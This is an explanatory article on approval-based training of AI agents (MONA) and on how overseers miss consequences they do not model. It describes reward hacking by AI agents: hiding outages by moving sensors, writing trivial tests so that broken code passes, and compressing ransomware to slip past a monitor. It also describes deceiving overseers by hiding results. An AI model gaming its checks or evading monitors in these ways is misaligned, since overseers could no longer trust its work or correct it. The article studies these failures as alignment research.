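# Approval-maximizing AI agents and the consequences their overseers do not model

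## What an overseer approves and what its forecast leaves out

An approval-maximizing agent is an AI system that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest. The overseer is the person, group or model whose judgment supplies the agent's training reward. It bases its rating, called approval, on the consequences it expects from the action, without waiting to observe the actual ones. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have discussed such agents since at least 2014, largely because an agent rewarded for results can learn to fake them. But a reward based on approval reflects only the consequences that someone forecast, so it does not penalize the agent for harms missing from the forecast.

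### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an approval-maximizing agent in 2014 using two characters, a human named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Hugh gets a few hours to consider an action and rates it on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano called this behavior approval-directed, as opposed to goal-directed behavior, in which an agent picks actions for their contribution to some outcome.

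Hugh, the overseer, predicts the consequences of an action, and Arthur, the agent, predicts how Hugh will judge it. Getting better at predicting Hugh's judgment doesn't let Arthur correct mistakes in Hugh's own predictions.

Christiano acknowledged that Arthur makes the chess moves Hugh thinks are good, rather than the moves that are good. Because a move has to look good to both of them, Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker player's. In chess, this means Arthur misses some brilliant moves. The limit is more worrying elsewhere, because Arthur gains no approval for benefits, and loses none for harms, that Hugh can't foresee.

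Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each outcome would be, because they determine how careful Arthur is about a danger. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a slightly slower detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would hold, the detour's expected rating is 0.995 and crossing's is still 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

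### Forecasts and results

An overseer can judge an action in advance by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. If a pipe repair has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a burst that costs $500, an overseer using this method counts the risk as a $5 cost every time. An overseer who scores results instead counts $500 when the pipe bursts and nothing when it doesn't. Over many repairs the two methods agree on average, provided the overseer has the odds right and has left nothing out. If the overseer has left something out, the methods differ, because a result includes every consequence that happened and was measured, predicted or not, while a forecast includes only what the forecaster put into it.

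That sounds like a case for scoring results, and reinforcement learning (RL) usually does so. In RL an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Ordinary RL credits an action with its own reward and also with the rewards that follow it later in the episode, meaning one run through the task. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the action taken at that step gets credit for

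$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimization puts $\gamma$ at 0, and the action gets credit for $r_t$ alone.

Rewarding an agent for results can lead to reward hacking, which *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes as the tendency of optimizers to exploit gaps between the reward that designers specify and what the designers want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires a combination of at least two actions, none of which is sufficient alone.

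An agent might run a water utility and earn reward for low labor costs and few recorded outages. In spring it moves the pressure sensors away from the oldest mains, and in summer it stops repairing those mains. Moving the sensors saves nothing by itself, but it keeps the outages caused by skipped repairs from being recorded, so the agent earns more reward by doing both. Ordinary RL can find this pair of actions because it credits the spring action with the reward that arrives in summer.

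Myopic optimization cuts that link, but it also removes the incentive for useful planning. Maintenance takes labor today and prevents outages next winter, so an agent whose reward counted only today's labor would have no reason to do any. To preserve useful planning, the overseer estimates how useful an action will be later and includes that forecast in the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this combination Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers at Google DeepMind, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that the aim is to prevent bad behavior even when nobody notices it (Filan, 2025).

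For that to work, the approval must not include outcome feedback, which is any reward or approval that depends on what actually happened or on a faithful simulation of it. The overseer can put a great deal of effort into the forecast, and Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and entire research projects as examples. But it should not use the observed outcome of the agent's action, because the more approval depends on achieved outcomes, the closer the scheme comes to ordinary RL.

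### A maintenance schedule with a missing cost

An agent of this kind could realistically maintain a water network. *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026) describes the problem in the mathematical form that RL normally uses, with the U.S. Virgin Islands as its case study. In the much simpler, invented example here, an agent schedules maintenance, and its overseer counts labor costs and outages within one year. The agent chooses between two schedules, and all figures are in the same unit.

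| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 100 |
| Cost the overseer counts | 20 | 5 |
| **Approval** | **80** | **95** |
| Cost the overseer does not count | 0 | 30 |
| **True value** | **80** | **65** |

The agent compares 95 with 80 and picks Plan B. Approval goes up by 15 and true value goes down by 15.

The overseer's value model is the set of consequences it considers, with the probability and value it assigns to each. A plan's modeled value is the part of its true value that comes from those consequences, and the rest is its unmodeled value. Plan B has a modeled value of 95 and an unmodeled value of −30. Approval equals modeled value here because the overseer is right about everything it considers, which is a benefit of 100 and labor that subtracts 5.

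The agent hasn't misbehaved by the standard of its training, either. It can choose Plan B without knowing about the damage the overseer left out or wanting to cause it. Even an agent that fully understood the damage would choose Plan B if it still maximized approval and the overseer's rating stayed at 95. This is single-step reward hacking under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, one undesired action with a high reward, though the agent hasn't exploited anything in the everyday sense. Filan distinguishes bad behavior that training rewarded from bad behavior that a system brings with it whatever the reward. Plan B is the first kind, because each round of training on these ratings makes the agent more likely to choose it.

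Approval in this example is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true value. A proxy that leaves something out can still lead to the right choice. If the uncounted loss had been 10 instead of 30, Plan B would have been worth 85 and the agent would have chosen well. The result depends largely on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for a high proxy score. Picking the best of ten thousand schedules applies much more pressure than picking the better of two. Whether that added pressure does more damage depends on how modeled and unmodeled value correlate across the candidates.

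### Corrosion and the new sealant

The table leaves open what the missing 30 consists of. Two quite different stories fit it.

In one example, Plan B saves labor by skipping a protective treatment, and the untreated pipes corrode and begin to leak after five years. Every engineer involved understands corrosion. If asked, the overseer would say that the pipes will corrode, and it could probably estimate the cost of the damage. But its forecast horizon is one year, so its rating leaves out that cost. If the overseer extends its horizon to ten years and everything else stays the same, its approval of Plan B falls from 95 to 65, and the agent switches to Plan A.

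In the other story, Plan B saves labor with a new sealant that goes on quickly but reacts with the lining of the pipes. Nobody has thought of this reaction, and it lies outside the overseer's hypothesis space, the full range of possibilities in its value model. An overseer that gives the reaction a one-in-a-thousand chance can multiply that chance by a very large loss and become alarmed, or raise the chance after an odd laboratory result. It can do neither if its model doesn't include the reaction. A ten-year horizon doesn't help, because the overseer still predicts those ten years without the reaction and arrives at 95. The overseer would miss the reaction even if it started in the second week, well inside the one-year horizon.

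A case similar to the sealant example occurred in New England. According to *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects*, a vinyl lining for water pipes came into use in 1968 after complaints about the water's taste and odor. The lining was applied as a slurry of resin and tetrachloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. No one discovered for more than a decade that large quantities of the solvent had stayed in the lining and were leaching into the drinking water. By then, about 100 cities and towns in Massachusetts and Rhode Island had roughly 750 miles of these pipes in total.

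It isn't a clean example of an unconceived consequence, though. The pipes dried for 48 hours before shipping, on the assumption that most of the solvent would evaporate by the time of installation. The error was inside the hypothesis space, since the decision-makers had considered the solvent but misjudged the amount. In the invented case, nobody made an estimate. Real failures will often mix the two, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether people underrated a danger or never thought of it.

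### Why this is not deception

An agent can also win approval by misleading its overseer about something the overseer does consider. Suppose Plan C has a benefit of 100 and a true labor cost of 35, but the agent reports the labor cost as 4. Approval is then 96 and true value is 65. These figures are similar to Plan B's, but here the overseer already counts labor as a cost and has a false figure for it. Anyone who checks the time sheets will find the error, and the overseer will then lower its rating to 65 under its existing standards.

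Even the most careful version of the same audit leaves Plan B's rating at 95, because every figure the overseer used is correct. To lower the rating, someone has to add a consequence to the overseer's value model or extend the period the model covers.

Deception is still a risk in approval-based training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Deception can also help preserve an omission in the overseer's forecast, as it would if the agent had test results on the sealant and hid them. But Plan B would have scored 95 even if no test results existed, so an overseer that could detect every lie would still approve it.

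Researchers disagree about how much a case like Plan B should count against approval. Farquhar and colleagues argue that without outcome feedback an agent has no incentive to pursue strategies whose payoff its overseer can't foresee, so harms like Plan B's would occur only by accident. Filan, drawing on a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo, replies that an overseer can foresee a plan's payoff but miss its harm, and that training then rewards the harmful plan because of the mistaken forecast. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to show overseers simulated outcomes of an action before they rate it, so that their ratings reflect more of its effects. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, keeps the same ratings but has the agent choose at random among highly rated actions, so that errors in the ratings affect its choices less.

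## When choosing the most approved action makes omitted consequences worse

A short calculation shows when stronger selection for approval is harmful, based on the correlation between the value that overseers model and the value they don't. Defenders and critics of approval can disagree about the inputs, but they have to accept the arithmetic.

### The correlation threshold

Let $X$ be the modeled value of a candidate action and $Y$ its unmodeled value. The overseer judges everything in its value model correctly, so approval equals $X$, while true value is $X + Y$. $X$ is scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). $Y$ has mean 0, standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$ with $X$. The average candidate therefore has a true value of 0, so an agent whose choices have a negative average true value would do better to pick at random.

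Assume also that $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal, which makes the average of $Y$ a straight-line function of $X$. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two, $r \cdot s$, divided by the variance of $X$, which is 1. Therefore

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = r s x, \qquad E[X + Y \mid X = x] = (1 + r s)\,x.$$

The agent chooses actions only by their approval, so once an action's approval is known, the fact that it was chosen gives no further information about $Y$. The expected true value of the chosen action is $(1 + rs)$ times its approval.

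More optimization pressure raises the top approval. The best of 10 candidates has an expected approval of about 1.54, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. If unmodeled value varies three times as much as modeled value ($s = 3$), the averages are as follows.

| Correlation $r$ | Multiplier $1 + 3r$ | Unmodeled value, best of 10 | True value, best of 10 | Unmodeled value, best of 10,000 | True value, best of 10,000 |
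|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 3.85 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.62 | −2.31 | 1.54 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.31 | −0.77 | −5.78 | −1.93 |

When the correlation $r$ is negative, stronger selection makes the omitted consequences worse. Stronger selection does net harm only if $r \cdot s$ is below −1, which for $s = 3$ means a correlation below about −0.33. At a correlation of −0.2, choosing the best of 10,000 actions instead of the best of 10 more than doubles the omitted loss, but it also more than doubles true value, because the modeled gains grow by more than the omitted loss.

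In this model, omission can make selection harmful on average only if unmodeled value varies more than modeled value, because a correlation can't go below −1. Approval and true value become negatively correlated at the same threshold. Above it, selecting for approval helps on average even when approval is a poor proxy. At $r = -0.2$, for example, the correlation between approval and true value is only about 0.13.

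These are averages, and a single choice can turn out much worse. With $r = 0$ and $s = 3$, roughly three in ten best-of-10 choices and one in ten best-of-10,000 choices have a negative true value. A good average may not be very reassuring if an omitted consequence can be irreversible.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) has a counterpart of this result that doesn't need normal distributions. It concerns a training method that keeps the runs that count as successes and has the agent imitate them. If a proxy decides what counts as success, then

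$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from the true criterion}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \text{correlation}.$$

The correlation is between the true and proxy advantages of the available actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average action. $\tilde I$ measures how strongly the action affects the chance of success under the proxy, and $I$ measures the same effect under the true criterion. The square root can't be negative, so the proxy makes the agent worse only when the correlation is negative.

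### Where a negative correlation comes from

Modeled and unmodeled goods often compete for the same labor, money, time or material. A crew that spends an hour applying a protective coating can't spend that hour on repairs the overseer counts this year. In the water-network example, moving from Plan A to Plan B raised modeled value by 15 and lowered unmodeled value by 30, a slope of −2, which is well past the threshold.

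Other factors raise the correlation. Planners vary in competence and care, and the better ones tend to write schedules that are both cheaper and easier on the pipes. Across all the schedules an overseer has seen, $r$ may well be positive, in which case selecting for approval also brings unmodeled benefits. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which studies imperfect rewards in language model training, likewise finds that some reward errors help, and notes that theorists still know little about what makes a good proxy.

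When a schedule wastes nothing, better planning can't save any more, so any further saving has to make something else worse. An agent that maximizes approval will save at the expense of whatever the overseer doesn't count. Strong selection for approval leads to exactly these schedules. A correlation between approval and the omitted consequences, estimated from ordinary actions, can therefore have the wrong sign for the actions the agent chooses.

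### A theorem on omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about this kind of competition. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes and wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of the room it leaves. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

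They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would loosen the constraint and let the robot raise a counted attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that ending at the minimum isn't necessarily bad, and their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below it.

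Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up. Under some technical conditions, the theorem applies if sensitivity shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. A trade that was worthwhile at first becomes a bad one, but the robot has no incentive to stop making it.

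Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts with 1 of each counted attribute and 7 of each omitted one, and the system raises the counted pair equally by lowering the omitted pair.

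| Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, each unit gained in the proxy reduces omitted value by only a seventh of a unit. The reduction reaches one unit when all four attributes equal 5. This is the threshold $r \cdot s = -1$ from the calculation above, and true utility peaks there. The last 0.14 gained in the proxy removes 2 units of diversity and well-being.

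The loss stops at 14.14 because the constraint is on squares, so the system gains nothing by pushing an omitted attribute below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses occur only when lowering an omitted attribute always frees more room under the constraint and the attribute can fall very far.

The harm depends on the shared constraint, which makes the robot give up omitted attributes to gain more of those in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remove this trade-off by requiring the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. With a suitable proxy, each gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, however hard the robot optimizes. When the robot can make the trade, diminishing returns determine when it starts to lower true utility, and the omitted attribute's minimum value determines how far utility can fall.

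An overseer that correctly forecasts the counted attributes and rates actions on them alone supplies such a proxy, so the result also applies to approval. But the theorem assumes that the proxy never changes, and an overseer that rates each new action could start counting something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who keeps switching the proxy to the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity. Under this scheme, if the robot moves slowly and doesn't waste resources, each round is guaranteed to help until the leading sensitivities are equal. If the robot might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

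But to pick the most sensitive attributes, the person needs to know how sensitive each one is. An overseer could know this for corrosion, but not for the sealant reaction.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a designer would have to supply to avoid catastrophe when an agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed reward based on outcomes. The paper compares two robots that act without knowing what the designer wants. One with random, untrained behavior falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent one that pursues a randomly chosen reward is likely to rearrange the world into something terrible. The paper calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of these two robots.

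To stay above the threshold, the reward has to carry at least this many bits of information about the designer's true preferences:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} \times D.$$

$D$ grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The quantity $p$ is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. Most safe outcomes will be unattainable, so the designer has to identify a long list of alternatives. For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might have to include millions or billions of outcomes.

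The size of that figure depends heavily on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, but human preferences are more regular than that. A second version of the theorem allows the agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can still be enormous in this case, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

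They also exclude rewards that rate actions directly, so the theorem does not formally cover approval. The bound is therefore a reason to worry about fixed outcome rewards, but only indirect evidence about approval.

Their positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is closer to the content feed. It states that for any limit on the number of bits, and under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than uninformed behavior.

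*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that adds a reward for reaching a stepping stone toward the real goal. Even if the added reward is small, an agent that maximizes its average reward may stay at the stepping stone and never go on to the goal. Approval also rewards stepping stones, but under myopic optimization the agent can't gain from collecting that reward repeatedly, so the overseer only has to rate moving on above staying put.

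### The optimizer's curse

So far we have assumed that the overseer is right about everything it considers. Real overseers also make noisy estimates, which cause a different problem when used to choose between options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who takes the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate alone is as likely to be too high as too low, because the chosen option tends to be one whose estimate was too high.

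*Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 10,000 worthless options it would be 3.85. The first row of the correlation table also shows 3.85, but there it is all real value. Although the overseer in that row omits a large consequence, the omission has no correlation with approval, so the chosen action is on average worth exactly what the overseer predicted.

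The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the option chosen then tends to be the best one. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this came from a faulty simulation. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced those figures, and the pattern remained.

The Bayesian remedy described in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is to start with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, then update it on the estimates and rank the options by the results. If true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrected figure is the estimate divided by $1 + \sigma^2$. An action with an estimate of 4 and noise of 2 drops to 0.8, while one with an estimate of 2 and noise of 1 drops to 1, so the second now ranks higher. If all the estimates are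 equally noisy, they shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, its author published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

This correction can't repair an omission, because the prior covers only the consequences in the overseer's value model. Suppose an overseer has both problems, with noise of 1, $s = 3$ and $r = -0.5$. It rates an action at 4, and the Bayesian correction properly lowers that to 2, the action's expected modeled value. The expected true value is −0.5 times 2, or −1. To correct for the omission too, the overseer would need an estimate of $r \cdot s$. The direct way to get one is to observe the unmodeled consequences of past actions, which requires somebody to notice them and start counting them.

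*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on how effective altruists choose which causes to fund, makes the related argument that the optimizer's curse is most worrying where uncertainty is large and poorly understood. It also expresses doubt that the proposed Bayesian fixes solve the problem in those cases.

### Heavy-tailed error

The harm from noise also depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution has light tails.

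Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the overseer's error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. About one action in 8,000 then has an error above 20, while only one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. An action that scores above 20 therefore almost certainly has an ordinary true value and a huge error. Such actions have an average true value of about 0.15, which falls to about 0.03 for actions that score above 100.

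Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about selecting actions that score above a threshold, when the score is true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the selected actions approaches the average for all actions as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true value of the selected actions instead grows without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

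A common safeguard can also fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting behavior, as measured by KL divergence. But the model can shift a tiny share of its probability onto outputs with extreme scores. Moving a share of $c/t$ onto outputs that score above $t$ raises the average score by about $c$, and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows.

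A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this, and Christiano's Hugh, who rates actions from 0 to 1, can't give an infinite score. But Kwa and colleagues warn against bounding a reward when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

If the omitted consequences $Y$ are themselves heavy-tailed but unrelated to approval, the agent doesn't select for their extreme values, and each choice has the same chance of an extreme result as a random action. This danger is also hard to detect from the ratings. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards in most of their tests of two reward models, and they take a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of light-tailed error. They mention an unusual exception, in which the reward is light-tailed but error and true value are both heavy-tailed. An overseer that omits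 a heavy-tailed consequence produces this case.

Even without heavy tails, dependence between error and true value can undo the benefits of selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal and the overseer misjudges only actions whose true value lies between −1 and 1. These errors have variance 4 and average zero at every level of true value. Yet an action that scores 6 almost always has a true value in that range and a large error, because only about one action in a billion is truly worth 6 or more. They state that true value tends to 0 as the required score rises. The arithmetic appears to give 1, the top of the range, but either way true value stops growing while the score keeps rising.

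They think dependence probably also explains why true performance declined under strong optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause a decline.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal from cases where it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the distinction without assuming independence. Under this distinction, over-optimization is useless in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed result but harmful when omission passes the $r \cdot s = -1$ threshold.

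### Types of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types. In the regressional type, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between them. In the extremal type, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. In the causal type, raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, for example because a common cause produced the correlation. In the adversarial type, an agent manipulates the proxy.

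The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the type of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat, and advises readers to "just use Bayes". Independent heavy-tailed error works by the same mechanism, but its effect resembles extremal Goodhart because the connection between score and true value disappears at high scores.

Omission can take several of these forms. With a fixed slope, as in the correlation calculation, it is regressional in the broad sense that approval tracks true value imperfectly. When modeled and unmodeled goods compete for resources, as in the content feed, it becomes extremal, because the proxy tracks true value well only until the omitted attributes run low.

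The failure can also be causal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, answer length may correlate with quality only because informative answers are both long and good, in which case selecting for length does not improve quality. In a water network, low maintenance costs might go with long pipe life because districts with new pipes have both. An agent that cuts maintenance in an old district gets the low costs without the long life. An overseer can omit a consequence even without an adversary, although an agent that hid test results from its overseer would add the adversarial type of failure.

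*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the regressional and extremal types as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to avoid, because they already know what to worry about. That seems fair for corrosion, but in the sealant case the overseer has no particular reason to suspect that its forecasts are no longer reliable.

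## The case that approval without outcome feedback keeps omitted harms accidental

Defenders of approval accept that an agent will sometimes cause harm that its overseer didn't foresee. They argue that such harm will be accidental, because a consequence the overseer doesn't foresee can't raise the rating, so the agent has no reason to seek it. They consider this much less dangerous than harm the agent is trained to cause, which can happen when reward depends on results and an unforeseen harm increases it.

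Christiano's *Approval directed agents* makes an early version of this argument. It points out that no other procedure would produce actions that Hugh, the overseer, rates more highly than those of Arthur, the agent, which Christiano calls comforting. Arthur chooses actions because Hugh would approve of them, so a consequence that never occurs to Hugh can't be Arthur's reason for acting. Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method and analyzed the incentives it creates.

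### No incentive beyond the current step

In a state $s_i$, MONA keeps the immediate reward of ordinary RL but replaces $v(s_{i+1})$, the total reward the agent can expect to collect from the next state onward, with approval:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\,\bigl(r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The immediate reward is $r^I$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's future prospects. Lindner told Filan that $r^I$ is often zero until the agent finishes its task, so approval has to guide the agent until then. Both $v$ and $r^A$ concern the future, but $v$ depends on the rewards the agent later collects, including any it gets by cheating, while $r^A$ depends on what the overseer expects.

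Theorem 3.1 describes how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if its action influences that quantity, which in turn influences the reward that training credits to the action. Under ordinary RL, an action changes the current state and, through it, every later state in the episode. All of these states affect rewards credited to the action, so the agent has a control incentive on all the states and rewards. Under MONA, only the current step's rewards are credited to the action, so the agent has a control incentive on the current state, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but on no later state or reward.

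The water-utility agent is now rewarded for moving the pressure sensors in spring only if the overseer thinks at the time that it is a good idea.

An agent with no incentive to control later states also has no incentive to prevent damage in them, unless the overseer's forecast includes that damage. A MONA agent choosing the new sealant has no incentive either to cause or to avoid the sealant's reaction with the pipe lining. Ordinary RL could sometimes prevent the damage. If the pipes leaked within the episode and somebody recorded the leaks, later rewards would fall and training would steer the agent away from the sealant, though it might also steer the agent toward preventing leaks from being recorded.

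The correlation calculation was for an agent that selects for approval alone. Theorem 3.1 is a reason to think a MONA agent does so. An agent trained on results may not, because among actions with equal approval it can favor the ones whose unmodeled effects raise its later rewards. But the theorem does not constrain the correlation $r$. If $r$ is negative, stronger selection for approval still makes the omitted harm worse, even if the agent is indifferent to it, so harm that is accidental in the defenders' sense can still be systematic.

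The theorem also assumes that approval contains no outcome feedback. In an experiment with loan applications, approval based on simulated outcomes brought multi-step hacking back.

Approval can support a great deal of planning. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn. If approval equals the future reward a particular expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In both results, doing well means earning the reward the designers specified. Suppose an engineer coats pipes out of professional habit, although her utility company scores only this year's costs. An agent that imitates her will coat the pipes too, but a MONA agent trained on her forecasts of this year's costs will skip the coating and score better than she does.

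### The spotlight

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that humans know how to evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to enlarge this area by helping overseers judge more complicated behavior. MONA instead removes the agent's incentive to leave it. An agent can still surprise its overseer without leaving the area, for instance by thinking of a new strategy and explaining why it would work.

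Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make a profit using a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware. The overseer didn't anticipate this but has a basic monitor that scans outgoing code. If the monitor's findings feed into the reward, ordinary RL might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would learn this only if compressing the code looked better to the overseer than leaving it alone. There is no reason why it should, so the protection doesn't depend on the overseer having thought of compression.

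This argument is a strong reply to the claim that a gap in the overseer's value model is always dangerous. Many hacks require steps that are useful only for the hack, and an overseer who doesn't see what a step is for won't reward it. Lindner told Filan that such steps often "look very weird" to humans. If a rater scores an odd step even slightly lower than a normal one, training will favor the normal one, even if the rater can't tell what the agent could be preparing.

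Moving pressure sensors away from the oldest mains is a step of this kind, because it takes labor and has no obvious use. Skipping a protective coating, by contrast, looks like ordinary thrift, and the overseer knows exactly why it saves money. The sealant goes on faster for reasons any engineer can follow, so the overseer understands the plan to use it but does not foresee the reaction. Lindner's filter removes steps whose only benefit is hidden from the overseer. It does little about steps that have an obvious benefit but also cause a hidden harm, which is where Filan, following Ngo, directs his main objection.

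The argument also relies on Farquhar and colleagues' stated assumptions that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous than multi-step ones. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and fewer chances to reach situations no human has experienced. Designers can also choose steps small enough that each has a limited effect.

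Those are good reasons to fear a multi-step scheme more than a single bad action, but they are weaker for a recurring omission. If an agent chooses a sealant for one pipe at a time, each choice is small and easy to inspect, but the overseer overlooks the same chemical reaction every time and the damage adds up across the network.

### Coding tests without credit for coverage

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing omission directly. They gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a short programming problem. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return, and then wrote a program. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. This setup, called test-driven development, represents future work in which people depend on an agent to help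 measure its own performance.

A fixed copy of the same model acted as overseer and rated the tests. Its instructions gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output was correct, 0.3 points if only one of these was true, and nothing if neither was. The researchers deliberately left out coverage, the range of cases that a set of tests checks, even though tests with poor coverage are nearly useless. As a result, ten copies of one easy test could earn full marks.

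The researchers trained one group of agents with ordinary RL and another with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Under ordinary RL, but not under MONA, the test-writing step also got credit for the program's later success. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems and evaluated on 500, ran each method with ten random seeds, and measured true performance with high-quality tests not used in training.

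After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agents were hacking heavily. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, one wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. A MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary RL agents' programs returned a constant value that matched the repeated test. Ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward, but MONA did much better on the held-out tests. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

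The difference was already visible after 300 to 400 steps, before the training curves showed any clear sign of hacking. Both agents wrote tests for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word. The ordinary RL agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

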